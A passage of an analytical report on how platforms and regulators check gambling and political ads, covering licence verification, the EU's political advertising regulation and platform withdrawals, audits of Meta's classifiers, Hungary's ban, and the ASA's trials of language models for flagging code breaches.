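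The most detailed accusations concern Meta. VNLOK, the trade association of licensed Dutch online gambling companies, says that more than 70,000 gambling ads appeared on Meta's platforms in the last quarter of 2025, and that over 95% were for illegal sites (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Gambling firms take Meta to court over illegal betting ads*). In September, VNLOK put the share of ads for illegal sites at nine in ten and summoned Meta to court (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *Legale gokbranche klaagt Meta aan om reclame illegale goksites*). On 20 November, Tupikova (2026, *VNLOK Files DSA Complaint Against Meta Over Gambling Ads*) reported that the association had asked the Commission to open a formal investigation under the DSA.

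These are allegations from an interested party, since VNLOK's members compete with the unlicensed sites. By the end of November, Meta had not responded to the court summons, according to Bjoerck's *The best way to fight a juggernaut is with an even bigger* (2026).

A study commissioned for KommAustria, the Austrian media regulator, independently found a similar problem. It identified 634,000 fraudulent or problematic ads on Facebook and Instagram within three months, of which 448,699, or about 71%, were for online gambling. The researchers' category is broader than "unlicensed", so this figure can't confirm VNLOK's percentage. MLex's *Scam ads on Meta platforms pose systemic risk, Austrian regulatory study says* (2026) reports that the study concluded scam advertising on the two platforms was a systemic risk under the DSA. This conclusion is not a ruling against Meta.

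If VNLOK's higher figure is right, an effective licence check could have stopped more than 66,500 ads in three months without anyone interpreting the law on bonuses or appeal to children. This would support verification, because the ads got through where the check was missing or failed. But a gambling certificate helps only if the system detects that an ad promotes gambling. An operator that presents its casino as a puzzle game may never be asked for a licence. A platform could close this gap by verifying every advertiser, or by continuing to check ads closely enough to identify what they sell.

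Sometimes an ad's wording suggests that the advertiser has no licence. More than 100,000 people in the Netherlands have put themselves on Cruks, a register that bars them from gambling, and every licensed site must turn them away. The radio station BNR found that unlicensed sites were aiming ads at these people on Facebook and Instagram. *Illegal gambling ads on Meta target vulnerable gamblers* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that BNR searched Facebook for terms such as "geen Cruks" ("no Cruks"). A site that promises to ignore the register is almost certainly unlicensed, and a simple text search could send its ad to a reviewer.

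### When a licensed company runs an unlawful ad

A company with a gambling licence can still run unlawful ads. The British rule on mixed bonuses applies specifically to licence holders, so a register lookup would miss every violation of it.

Targeting can also be unlawful. In *A significant minority of Dutch gambling adverts on social media illegally targeted*, Xiao and Deery (2025) used Meta's public ad archive to show that a significant minority of Dutch gambling ads were illegally aimed at adults under 24. They want the regulator to enforce the age rule more strictly and Meta to make it easier to follow. For example, Meta could automatically set the minimum age for Dutch gambling ads to 24. The advertiser's certificate would then determine which settings the advertiser could use, and no one would have to read the ad.

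Supporters can also reply that licensed companies have more to lose, because a regulator can fine them or withdraw their licence. Platforms can also act on a regulator's findings. Google, for example, may revoke a financial advertiser's verification because of regulatory warnings, settlements or rulings about its business practices. These penalties should discourage repeat violations, but they come too late for people who saw the first ad. A platform still has to review that ad's content to prevent it from running.

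### Registers that don't match

Checking a register is simple only if the register contains the information a platform needs. The Gambling Commission's public register includes licence holders' trading names and web domains, so software can check whether an ad links to a licensed site. If a register listed only company names, the platform would have to work out whether "Lucky Harbour" is a brand of the licensed company or an impostor.

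Even within one country, different products can require different registers. In the UK, Google checks casinos against the Gambling Commission's licences. According to Google's policy notice, since October 2024 it has also accepted ads for raffles and prize draws from operators registered with the Fundraising Regulator or the Scottish Charity Register.

In some places there is no licence to check. One Google application form covers American lottery couriers, which buy lottery tickets for customers. For some states, applicants must attach a copy of the state's courier licence, while for others they need one from another state that requires it. Google therefore treats the other state's approval as a sign that the company is trustworthy, although that approval doesn't show whether the ad is legal where it will run.

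A copy of a licence can also be out of date, because the regulator may have suspended the licence since issuing it. Google requires advertisers to reapply after a material change, but this relies on them to report the problem. A platform could instead check the regulator's register every day and pause the account when the licence is no longer valid.

For software to check advertisers, regulators would have to publish their registers in a format it can read, with each company's legal name, brands, domains, licensed products and current status. Some laws would need more fields. Bulgaria's register would have to list each operator's permitted website and social media channels, and the FCA's would have to list each ad that one firm has approved for another.

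### Affiliates and creators

Many gambling ads come from affiliates, which don't need their own licence in most countries. Google therefore checks where they send people. An affiliate without a licence may link only to operators licensed in the country its ad targets, and its site must state this in the footer.

Suppose a comparison site lists ten casinos and advertises in both Britain and the Netherlands. If one of the casinos has only a British licence, the site breaks Google's rule in the Netherlands. The platform has to check ten licences in two countries, and repeat the checks whenever the site changes a link. Bulgaria requires affiliates like this one to hold a licence themselves, which gives a platform one more register entry to check but doesn't show whether every link is lawful.

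Creators are harder to include because they can promote a casino in their own videos without buying an ad. *Social media influencers steer millions of Europeans to unlicensed gambling websites* (Peigné, Maggiore and colleagues, 2026) found that popular YouTube and Twitch personalities profited from promoting dozens of blacklisted betting sites. These promotions don't go through an advertising account, so there is no certificate to ask for.

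But regulators already publish lists of illegal gambling sites, and YouTube or Twitch could check the links in a video's description against them without deciding whether the video is an ad. An operator could get around this by opening a new domain. Blocking links to any unlicensed gambling site would be more effective, if the platform could recognise a new domain as a gambling site. Neither method would catch a creator who only says the casino's name aloud.

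### What verification costs lawful advertisers

Verification is free, but preparing for it takes work. PPC Land gives the example of a gambling group that offers both real-money games and social casino games in eight countries. The group has to apply separately for each country and category, and keep the two kinds of game in separate Google Ads accounts. A large group can give this work to its compliance department. A small operator may need the same documents for each country but has fewer ads to spread the work across.

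Focus Gaming News' *Google tightens gambling ad certification rules* explains that even licensed operators, in Africa as elsewhere, can lose access to Google Ads if they fail Google's own checks. An operator that has obeyed every rule could lose its Google certificate because of its agency's other clients. Many small businesses use an agency that runs its clients' ads from one manager account. If many of those clients break the gambling rules, Google can bar the agency from applying for new certificates. In its March notice, Google said it would also revoke existing certificates, but in the September version it said only that it may.

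Supporters can answer that a lawful advertiser completes the process once per country instead of defending every ad, and benefits when unlicensed competitors disappear. VNLOK's members evidently want stricter controls on gambling ads, since they are suing Meta over the lack of them. But they are established licence holders, so their support is weak evidence of how heavy the burden would be for a small company, or for one that has to prove it doesn't need a licence.

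If a register lists a company's domain, the company could prove that it controls the domain, and the platform could fetch the licence details from the register. A small operator would no longer have to upload the same licence for every application, but it would still have to explain its connection to any agency or sister company that advertises on its behalf.

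## The case for withdrawing from a category: political ads in the EU

Checking the advertiser works best where a regulator keeps a list of who may advertise. The EU has no such list for political ads, and whether an ad is political can depend on what its sponsor hopes to achieve. A platform that finds political ad rules too hard to apply can stop selling the ads. Google stopped across the EU on 22 September 2025 and Meta on 6 October, shortly before new EU rules took effect. TikTok has refused political ads since 2019.

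Refusing political ads appeals to a company because it reduces the work of compliance. The platform still has to recognise political ads, but it doesn't have to meet the series of conditions that apply to each one it accepts. How much work this saves depends on how hard the ads are to recognise.

### Two tests for a political ad

*Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It allows political ads, subject to conditions. An ad is political if it meets either of two tests.

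Under one test, any message by, for or on behalf of a "political actor" counts as political advertising, unless it is purely private or purely commercial. Political actors include parties, candidates, members of governments, holders of elected office down to the local level, and organisations set up solely to influence a vote. The term also covers bodies "directly or indirectly related to the sphere of activity" of a party, which are much harder to check against a list.

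The other test concerns the message and applies to any sponsor, including a company or a charity. The message counts if it is "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, voting behaviour, or a legislative or regulatory process at any level from a town council to the EU. A reviewer must consider all the ad's features, including its content, sponsor, language, timing, audience and objective. There must be a clear and substantial link between the message and its potential influence, and the reviewer may not infer that link from the ad's actual effect alone.

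Official information about how to vote is exempt. Other official communication from public authorities is also exempt, unless it is liable and designed to influence a vote or a law. To apply this second exemption, the reviewer must therefore interpret the same open-textured term again.

The European Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025), a consultation draft, gives examples of what counts as political advertising. A local politician who owns a hotel can advertise holiday packages there without the ad being political. A campaign that responds to a specific amendment in parliament is probably political, while an information campaign that starts after a law is adopted probably isn't. A campaign that promotes a type of infrastructure while parliament is debating a bill to encourage it is likely to count, unless the facts show that the timing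 is a coincidence.

Suppose a manufacturer of heat pumps runs the same ad, "Heat your home without gas", three times in one year. In March nobody is discussing a heating law, and the ad is commercial. In June parliament is debating a subsidy for heat pumps, and the ad may well be political. By November the subsidy is law, and the ad is probably commercial again. To tell these cases apart, a review system would need a calendar of bills in 27 national parliaments and of regional and local rule-making, as well as some evidence of why the manufacturer chose June.

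The draft lists questions that can help, such as whether the message relies on emotional appeals or whether its sponsor has a political agenda. It recommends weighing the answers together but sets no threshold. A platform could put these questions in a prompt, but two careful reviewers could give the same answers and still reach different verdicts.

### What the law requires for each ad

Regulation 2024/900 makes the sponsor the main source of information. Advertising sellers must ask customers to declare whether their ads are political, and customers are responsible for answering truthfully. The seller must demand a correction if the answer is manifestly wrong, meaning the error is apparent from the ad, the sponsor's identity or the context without further research. According to the recitals, this does not create a general duty to check whether declarations are true.

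Each political ad then needs a prominent label. The label must state that the ad is political, name the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, and identify any election or bill the ad is linked to. It must also disclose any targeting and include or point to a fuller notice, which covers the amount spent, whether the money came from public or private sources and from inside or outside the EU, and how many people the ad reached. If the publisher can't complete or correct this information promptly, it must not run the ad.

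The limits on targeting online ads are even stricter. A company may use personal data to choose who sees a political ad only if it collected the data from that person and obtained their explicit consent specifically for political advertising. It may not build profiles from sensitive data such as political opinions, ethnicity or health. It also may not use personal data to target anyone it knows to be at least a year below voting age. Most sponsors from outside the EU may not buy ads about a vote in the three months before it.

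Software could handle much of this once an ad is classified as political, because it can add a required label and check a database for consent. Deciding which ads the duties apply to is the difficult step.

### Narrower laws in Washington State and France

Other legislatures have defined political ads more narrowly. Washington State requires companies that sell political ads to keep records of each ad's sponsor and cost and, for online ads, the audience and number of views. Anyone may ask to see these records. The requirement covers only ads about candidates and ballot measures, so it doesn't apply to an ad about a bill in the state legislature.

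France relies partly on a ban in its electoral code, which forbids paid election propaganda in the press and audiovisual media, including online, from six months before the month of an election. *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (Dobber, Ó Fathaigh and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) explains that many European democracies have banned paid political advertising on television during elections for decades, to stop wealthy interests from distorting the vote. A reviewer applying the French ban needs the election date, which is public, and must then judge whether the ad is election propaganda, which is separate from lobbying on a bill.

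Platforms have sometimes stopped selling political ads even under a narrower definition, which should make the ads easier to recognize. In 2018, Google and Facebook announced that they would stop selling state and local political ads in Washington State, and a court later fined Meta under the state's law. Google has also stopped selling political ads in France, Canada and Brazil. The breadth of the EU's definition therefore can't fully explain such withdrawals.

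### Why Google and Meta left

Google announced its decision in November 2024. Kroeber-Riel (2024), the company's head of government affairs for Europe, gave the reasons in *An update on political advertising in the European Union*. The definition could cover ads on an extremely wide range of issues, which Google would find difficult to identify reliably at scale. There was also too little reliable data on local elections, and technical guidance might arrive only months before the law applied.

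The complaint about timing was reasonable. The European Commission's *Guidelines to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025), the final version of the draft that had an example like the heat-pump one, are dated 8 October 2025. The law began to apply two days later, and by then both companies had withdrawn.

Others shared the concern about data. Sellers of advertising had "no reliable source of information" for checking whether a customer was a political actor, according to a contribution from the media sector that Euronews (2025) quoted in September. The European Broadcasting Union, which represents public broadcasters, was unsure whether some unpaid ads on public issues fell within the definition. The law requires member states to publish election dates, but these don't identify the candidates, let alone the organisations close to them.

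The law requires platforms to get a declaration from each advertiser and correct manifest errors, not to find every political ad unaided, so Google's point about scale is weaker than it first appears. A platform that had asked the heat-pump manufacturer, received the answer "commercial" and seen nothing obviously wrong would have a good argument that it had done its duty. But the Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their political advertising services pose to elections, so they could not safely rely on the declaration alone.

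In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (July 2025), Meta, unlike Google, objected mainly to the restrictions on targeting and delivery, and to the complexity and legal uncertainty of the new duties. Meta said it could either build an advertising product that "doesn't work for advertisers or users", with no guarantee that regulators would accept it, or stop running these ads. Clearer examples of what counts as political would have helped Google, but they would not have removed Meta's objection to the consent rules.

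As an alternative to withdrawing, the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of organisations that support democracy, asks platforms to reconsider selling political ads that don't depend on tracking and profiling. Such an ad could run for everyone in a city, as a billboard does. Meta evidently thinks few advertisers would want these ads, but nobody has tested this because Meta withdrew.

### Objections from candidates, charities and researchers

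The withdrawal closed a large market. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* covers a sample of more than 110,000 ads that 968 candidates and 453 parties ran on Facebook and Instagram in 25 member states for the 2024 European election. Euronews (2025) expected candidates and advocacy groups to move to traditional media, which are typically more expensive and less efficient.

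Small parties and local candidates may lose most from the withdrawal. AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025), an opinion article by a researcher who tracks political ads, notes that a candidate for mayor can use targeting to reach only voters in that city, and that parties for pensioners or animal rights use it to find their supporters. The article also disputes how common elaborate targeting was, since ads with three or more targeting criteria took only about 7% of the budget in the median election studied.

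A reasonable argument for the ban is that it takes the most from parties that already have money. In eight of the ten EU countries that the AlgoSoc article compares, centre-left and centre-right parties accounted for at least half of political ad spending on Meta. The article accepts this argument but predicts that the advantage will shift to others, such as politicians who attract press coverage or whose divisive posts the platforms' algorithms spread for free. It does not measure whether elections have become more or less equal since the ban.

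Political ads also have a stronger claim to protection than casino ads. According to Dobber and colleagues, the European Court of Human Rights treats a party's paid television advertising during an election as political speech, and freedom of expression also protects political advertising online. That right primarily limits governments, and a company may generally choose which ads to sell. But if platforms stopped selling political ads under a law, the government that wrote it has some reason to review it.

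Charities largely agree with Google about the definition but disagree about what to do. Simon, who works at the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), warned before the law applied that its vague language could cover advocacy campaigns and civic discussion. EPD's *TTPA Cheatsheet* (2026), a guide for charities, adds fundraising to the list. The law allows a charity to run a political ad with a label, but Google and Meta don't allow the ad at all. The guide identifies the platforms' policies as the real barrier.

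Meta's ad policy goes further than EU law by banning "social issue" ads, a category the law doesn't use. An environmental charity's appeal about air pollution might be lawful without any label, because it isn't aimed at a bill or election, and still fall under Meta's ban. The law has a rule for charities that contact their own members and subscribers, but that rule doesn't help them reach new supporters.

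Researchers objected most strongly to the loss of records. Google removed public access to its archive of European political ads, which went back seven years. Under the new law, a public EU repository is to hold all online political ads, but the Commission had until April 2026 to settle its technical details. In the meantime, advertisers reported on themselves. In the Dutch election of October 2025, only 43 of the 65 campaigns tracked in the AlgoSoc article reported which media they had used. The three biggest campaigns that did not report this had together spent more than €3.2 million.

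### Facebook's accuracy before the ban

A ban on political ads can work only as well as the platform recognises them. Two audits tested how well Meta could do this when it still accepted such ads. During that period, advertisers had to declare political ads and add a "paid for by" notice, and Meta looked for undeclared ones.

*An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) analysed 33.8 million ads from 215,030 advertisers. Facebook's political archive contained 4.2 million of those ads. The important group was about 189,000 ads from July 2020 to February 2021 that the advertisers had not declared as political, and that Facebook had either flagged as political or, in the researchers' judgement, should have flagged.

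Facebook was wrong about 83% of this group. In the United States, 55% of the ads it flagged were not political. Worldwide, it missed 61% more ads than it flagged. Among clearly political pages, the rate of missed ads was up to 53 times higher in some countries than in the United States.

The 83% excludes the millions of ordinary ads that Facebook correctly ignored and the great majority of political ads, which advertisers declared. It measures only how well Facebook handled the rest. It probably understates the missed ads, because the researchers looked for them on clearly political pages and would not have counted an ad from a car maker campaigning against a tax.

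Some of the false alarms are hard to explain. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes a Las Vegas car dealer's ad that began "Shopping for a new car?" and a local news ad about the number of COVID-19 cases. Edelson told WXPR (2021) that health messages caused so much trouble that Facebook exempted government health bodies from its political rules. The exemption did not cover a community group advertising a weekend vaccine drive, and Le Pochat feared Facebook might take down such an ad.

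The audit also covered Facebook's earlier, temporary ban on political ads in the United States around the 2020 election. The researchers found that advertisers kept running undeclared political ads.

*Beyond the Guidelines* (Bouchaud and Liénard, 2024) examined Meta's moderation of political ads in 16 EU countries. More than 60% of the ads that Meta moderated as political fell outside its own guidelines on political advertising. Meta caught an estimated 7.7% of the political ads that advertisers had not declared. Both figures are based on Meta's guidelines, so its accuracy under the two tests of the new EU law could be better or worse.

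Both audits found that Meta often missed political ads and often flagged ads that weren't political. The audits are several years old, and language models are much better now, so neither shows how well Meta's current system would do. But Meta made these errors while enforcing a policy it had written itself, for a category it had been trying to recognise since 2018.

### Hungary after the ban

Two groups monitored the ban in Hungary before its parliamentary election of 12 April 2026. Hungary was a demanding test because advertisers there had spent about €10.6 million on political ads on Google and Meta in the first nine months of 2025, and 87% of that money came from the government and organisations close to it.

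*The Houdini Ads* (Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Budapest think tank Political Capital, found that the ban removed most political ads and led most of the big political advertisers to stop or to run ads that were far less political. The study also found many ads that should not have run. The table adds counts from *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a brief that Liberties wrote for the European Commission, partly from Political Capital's data. All the counts are for Meta.

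| Ads that the researchers examined | Period | Share that Meta acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 76 ads from the National Resistance Movement, a pro-government group | 10 October to 4 December 2025 | 47 removed (62%) |
| 1,257 ads on three pages promoting the justice minister, a candidate | 9 October 2025 to 26 January 2026 | 45 classed as political (4%) |
| 129 ads on a page called "Not Our War" | To mid-February 2026 | 15 removed (12%), reportedly for violent images |
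| 456 ads on 20 pages affiliated with Fidesz, then the governing party | 1 January to 11 February 2026 | 31% classed as political by 13 February, 71% by 16 February |

The shares range from 4% to 71%, so none of them represents Meta's accuracy in general. The researchers chose pages where they expected to find political ads and decided for themselves which ads were political. Political Capital picked the National Resistance Movement for its striking videos and large reach. An advertiser that prominent might attract more reviews than most, or be better at getting ads approved.

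Comparing Meta's decisions with one another avoids part of this problem. The National Resistance Movement ran the same video in 30 ads that differed only in their target audience. Meta classed 21 of them as political but not the other nine. It is hard to see how both decisions could be right, whatever definition Meta was using.

Meta also often removed ads late. Of the 47 ads it removed, ten had run for less than an hour, but 18 had run for at least a week. The group's most popular video reached 28 million views in a country of fewer than ten million people, while a similar video that the group didn't advertise had 28,000 views. For the Fidesz pages, the rise from 31% to 71% within three days shows that Meta could recognise many of the ads, but only after they had run for some time.

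Government messages raise a different problem. In October 2025 the prime minister's office ran an ad on Google urging people to fill in a government questionnaire, with the text "The West's puppets want to raise taxes". Google classed it as non-political. The EU definition exempts official information, but an ad that attacks the government's opponents six months before an election is hard to describe as information. Hunyadi and colleagues counted it as political.

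Much less is known about Google overall, because it deletes ads from its public archive after stopping them, while Meta keeps them visible. Monitors can therefore count Meta's late removals, but can count Google's only if someone saved the ads while they ran. Google had also moved 60–70% of its old political ads in Hungary into other categories before the ban, according to *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition*.

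A weakly enforced ban mostly restrains the parties that obey it, and this one affected the parties unevenly. In the six weeks when Fidesz pages ran 456 ads, the pages of the main opposition party, TISZA, ran none, and those of the smaller Democratic Coalition ran one. TISZA had also spent relatively little on ads before the ban, so the ban alone may not explain the gap.

A labelling system might also have failed in Hungary. In January 2026, an official reply to a freedom of information request indicated that the government had named no authority to enforce the new law and set no penalties. If Google and Meta had kept selling political ads, advertisers who hid the nature of their ads would have faced little risk of punishment by the state. A fair test would compare the withdrawal with a labelling system under the same government, but nobody has been able to observe one.

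### The ban still needs a classifier

Google's *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) forbids political advertising "as defined under EU Regulation 2024/900" and repeats the two tests. In 2024, Google had argued that it would struggle to identify these ads reliably. It must still identify them under that definition to reject them, but it no longer has to handle the labels, notices and consent forms that would follow identification.

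A ban on political ads may make the classifier's task harder. Under a labelling system, an advertiser who honestly declares an ad as political can still have it published, but under a ban the platform rejects it. Advertisers who would have declared their ads now either stay away or submit them as something else, and the platform loses its best source of information about which ads are political.

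Bouchaud and Liénard estimated that 7.7% of undeclared political ads are caught. In a hypothetical example with 1,000 political ads and a system that catches that share, advertisers who must label their ads might declare 950 and hide 50. The system would catch four of the 50, so 954 ads would run with a label and 46 without. If political ads were banned instead, advertisers might withdraw 850 and submit the other 150 undeclared. The system would catch about 12, and 138 would run without a label. The ban would remove most political ads, as in Hungary, but triple the number of unlabelled ones.

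These proportions are invented, and the result depends on them. If only 30 advertisers submitted ads despite the ban, fewer unlabelled ads would run than before. The calculation still shows that a ban with a weak classifier works mainly by deterring advertisers. A better classifier would reduce unlabelled ads under either system.

A platform that withdraws from political advertising still has some legal duties. Under Regulation 2024/900, it must ask each advertiser whether an ad is political. If it publishes a political ad and then removes it for breaking its own terms, it must keep the ad's disclosure information available for seven years. Liberties wants the Commission to confirm that ads removed or rejected under a platform's ban belong in the public repository. A political ad that gets past the ban is still legally a political ad, and it will have run without the required label.

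A ban would be easier to enforce if platforms applied it to accounts. Meta verified many Hungarian candidates before October 2025, so it could block all ads from their pages without reading them. The English version of Meta's policy seems to allow this, because it covers any ad by or about a candidate. *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* points out that the Hungarian version can be read as covering such ads only if they aim to influence an election. Meta's decisions in Hungary fitted the narrower reading. Google avoids this ambiguity by stating that only the English text of its policies counts.

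Blocking accounts would have drawbacks too. The politician with a hotel could no longer advertise rooms from a blocked page, although EU law treats those ads as commercial. Blocking would also affect only the advertisers a platform already knows to be political. The heat-pump manufacturer would not be one of them, so someone would still have to decide in June whether its ad was meant to sell heat pumps or to help pass the subsidy.

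## Can a machine decide the legal question from the ad?

The heat-pump manufacturer's purpose in June doesn't appear in its ad, so a reviewer couldn't settle that case from the ad alone. Many other rules seem to depend only on what an ad contains, such as a slimming claim, a cartoon or a drinker who looks about twenty. The best public evidence on whether a model can apply such rules comes from Britain's ASA, whose staff checked a language model's verdicts against the code they enforce.

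### The alcohol trial

The ASA's monitoring system captures ads from social media, search engines and websites, and flags ads for experts to assess. The experts' findings then go back into the system. According to the ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*, the system supported 36 projects that year.

Earlier projects mostly looked for specific problems. The alcohol trial, which the ASA published in October 2025, was the first time it had checked so many ads against a whole section of the CAP Code. The ASA hoped to find violations it had not known to look for.

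The nearly 6,000 paid ads came from one month in early 2025 and advertised venues and events as well as drinks. The language model received the text and images of each ad. Its prompt contained the rules in section 18, examples from past rulings, and principles that the ASA's experts use to assess similar ads. The model flagged some ads as more likely to break a rule and gave a reason for each flag. The ASA reviewed the flagged ads and also tested a sample of the others to estimate how many violations the model had missed.

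About 40% of the flagged ads contained a possible breach (the precision), and the model flagged about 65% of all the ads with possible breaches (the recall). Possible breaches include borderline cases on which the experts had not reached a final view, so precision would be lower if only clear breaches counted. Recall is less certain than precision because it depends on how many possible breaches the experts found in the sample of unflagged ads.

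### Which rules the model handled well

The ASA reports very strong results on the more definitive rules, but says that rules requiring context or subjective interpretation are still hard to automate. It gives no error rates for individual rules, but illustrates the difference with five mock-ups based on real ads.

One mock-up shows a beer described as "alcohol free" with no statement of its strength. The model flagged the omission, and the experts agreed. A reviewer can apply this rule just by checking that the figure is there and easy to see. The model also flagged "alcohol free" as possibly misleading. Many such beers do contain up to 0.5% alcohol, but the model would need the label or recipe to determine whether this one does.

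The slimming claim "Gentle on the Waistline" takes slightly more interpretation because it mentions neither calories nor weight, but recognising it as a weight-control claim is enough to decide the case. The model and the experts also agreed about an ad for a student event that encouraged heavy drinking with the words "Get Pounded on Smirnoff".

Appeal to children and social success were harder to judge. For example, the experts left undecided two ads that the model had flagged, one with flying underwear and another that combined cartoon imagery with cheap drinks. These examples show that a reasonable flag can leave the legal question open, for the experts as well as for the model.

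The experts rejected about 60% of the model's flags, but all five mock-ups show flags they considered justified. A few examples of rejected flags would have been more useful for understanding how the model fails.

### Why the share of violations matters

Suppose 4% of 6,000 ads, or 240, have possible issues, which is close to the ASA's estimate for alcoholic drinks. With 65% recall, the model catches 156 of them and misses 84. With 40% precision, it flags 390 ads in total, so it wrongly flags 234, or about 4.1% of the 5,760 compliant ads.

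The table varies the share of ads with issues and keeps the recall and this 4.1% rate constant. The last row uses 48%, the share the ASA found among ads for alcohol-free drinks.

| Share of 6,000 ads with issues | Ads with issues | Caught | Missed | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30 | about 20 | about 10 | about 243 | 7% |
| 4% | 240 | 156 | 84 | 234 | 40% |
| 48% | 2,880 | 1,872 | 1,008 | about 127 | 94% |

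Precision falls to about 7% in the first row because there are hardly any violations to find, while the compliant ads produce about as many false alarms as before. A real model's error rates would also vary by type of ad.

A regulator choosing what to investigate can use such a model even when most of its flags are wrong. If the ASA's experts read the 390 flagged ads, they find 156 with possible issues, compared with about 16 if they read 390 ads chosen at random. Even in the first row, the roughly 260 flagged ads contain about 20 violations, while a random selection of the same size contains one or two. When a flag is wrong, the experts lose some reading time, but the ad keeps running.

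If 4% of ads violated the rules, a platform that automatically rejected every flagged ad would block 234 compliant ads along with 156 that had issues, some of them only borderline. Another 84 ads with issues would still run. The platform could have people check the flagged ads first, as the ASA does. But the model flagged 6.5% of the ads in this example, so a platform with a million alcohol ads would need people to review 65,000 of them.

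A more promising option is to block ads automatically only under rules where the ad itself shows whether it complies, such as the one on stating a drink's strength, and send other flagged ads to human reviewers. The platform would first have to measure precision for each of those rules. The ASA's 40% figure covers the whole of section 18, so the platform can't tell from it which rules are safe to automate.

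### The newer gambling checks

Models have improved considerably since early 2025, and the ASA now uses them more ambitiously. The ASA's *All eyes on the World Cup*, written during the 2026 tournament, describes monthly checks of more than 10,000 paid ads from licensed gambling operators against all the gambling rules in the Code. The model, working as an agent, identifies possible problems in an ad and then searches past ASA decisions for similar cases, but experts still make the final decision.

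The ASA says its newer tools are more accurate, but it has not published their precision or recall. Between the start of 2026 and the tournament, it acted on 17 gambling ads that its AI systems had found. If the checks had run at full scale for only three months, that would be fewer than one in 1,700 of the ads checked. The ASA may not have acted on every violation, and its system must have missed some. But if violations by licensed operators are nearly that rare, even a much better model than the one in the alcohol trial could produce mostly false alarms.

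### Does this person look under 25?

Britain sets an age limit of 25 for people in gambling ads as well as alcohol ads. The regulator, the ASA, examined both in *The Depiction of Under 25s in Alcohol and Gambling Ads Online* (July 2026). Its system captured about 13,000 ads from July to November 2025, including companies' ordinary social media posts as well as paid ads. An age-prediction model found faces in 4,841 of them.

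The model flagged anyone who might be under 30, and experts then judged whether that person was, or seemed to be, under the legal limit of 25. The five-year margin makes the system less likely to miss a 24-year-old who looks 27, but it gives the experts more ads to check.

The experts found a clear breach in 1.7% of the ads with faces and a possible breach in another 7.8%. Both were more common in alcohol ads (2.5% and 10.8%) than in gambling ads (0.4% and 3.4%). The ASA had focused on popular brands with links to youth culture and on advertisers with past violations, so the rates for all alcohol and gambling ads may be lower. The ASA did not report how often the age model was wrong.

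The possible breaches were ads in which some viewers might think a person was under 25. Estimating people's real ages more accurately would not settle these cases, because the rule also covers people who are old enough but look too young. Someone has to decide how young a person must look, and to how many viewers, before the ad breaks the rule.

An ad can break the age rule without showing a face. The ASA's ruling on *Mark Anthony Brands (UK) Ltd*, which came out of this monitoring, covered three Instagram stories from the drinks brand White Claw. One showed only the lower bodies of several people holding cans, with the hashtag "#studentwavemaker", a name used by members of White Claw's student ambassador programme. The ASA concluded that viewers would take the people for students under 25, so the story broke the rule. An age-prediction model that looks for faces would have had nothing to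 assess. A language model might have detected the hashtag, but only if someone had instructed it to treat such clues as evidence of age.

The gambling rule has an exception that depends on where the picture appears. A betting company may show an athlete aged 18 to 24 on a page where customers can place a bet, if the picture illustrates a bet on that athlete. The same photograph of a 22-year-old striker could therefore be allowed on the company's website and forbidden in its paid ad on a social network.

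### Appeal to children: two rulings

A ruling from 2026 shows how fine the distinctions can be under the rule on "strong appeal" to under-18s. The ASA's *Videoslots Ltd* concerns a Facebook ad for the casino Mr Vegas that showed artwork from several slot games. The ASA considered four of the pictures:

| Picture | Strong appeal? | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Large pink elephant | Yes | "Cute", similar to children's cartoons and to imagery from the *Ice Age* films |
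| Robot shark | Yes | Not cute, but a robot with exaggerated features against a bright background |
| Bubbly, multi-coloured lettering with a candy theme | No | No recognisable sweets or characters |
| Fisherman with a large fish | No | Muted colours, a fairly lifelike fish, and an activity less likely to attract children |

A model that only searched for bright colours and cartoon drawings might well flag all four. To reach the ASA's verdicts, it would have to weigh these features as the ASA does. The ASA's guidance also lists pirates with exaggerated features among the characters to avoid, which counts against the casino's plan to advertise 20 free spins with a cartoon pirate.

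Mr Vegas replied that it had set the minimum age for the ad to 18 in Meta's system. To assess this defence, the ASA used survey evidence, which analysis of the picture could not have supplied. In research by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, an estimated 20% of 8- to 17-year-olds with their own online profile had a registered age of 18 or over. The ASA therefore considered it likely that a significant number of children could see the ad.

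Past rulings can help a model imitate the regulator, but the regulator sometimes changes its mind. In June 2025, the ASA ruled against television and video-on-demand ads for "Ladbucks", tokens that customers of the bookmaker Ladbrokes could collect and exchange for free spins and bets. The ASA later replaced that ruling with *LC International Ltd*, which reversed the decision. SBC News' *ASA overrules Ladbrokes Ladbucks decision* (2026) reports that the regulator found the tokens' similarities to V-Bucks and Robux, currencies in two popular video games, too generic to create strong appeal to under-18s. The ASA also noted that loyalty schemes for adults use tokens, and that the Ladbucks token had dark colours and looked like a poker chip.

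The ads and the rule had stayed the same, so a model that flagged the ads would have agreed with the ASA in 2025 and disagreed after the reversal. A platform that puts past rulings into its prompts must therefore remove any that the regulator has withdrawn, and find the earlier decisions that relied on them. It also can't expect a model to predict the regulator's verdicts more reliably than the regulator's experts.

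### Can a model give legal reasons?

The alcohol model explained each of its flags, but the ASA did not publish an assessment of how good the explanations were. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2025) evaluates explanations for a different question, whether an Instagram post is advertising under the Dutch Advertising Code. Influencers often leave this unclear. In Britain, ASA and CAP found that 34% of the influencer ads they reviewed had no disclosure.

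The Dutch dataset contained 1,143 posts in English: 592 properly disclosed ads, 127 hidden ads and 424 ordinary posts. The researchers removed labels such as "#ad" so the models couldn't just search for them. They tested three small, inexpensive models with three prompts. One prompt gave only the names of the relevant codes, another included their full text, and the third added the official explanatory notes.

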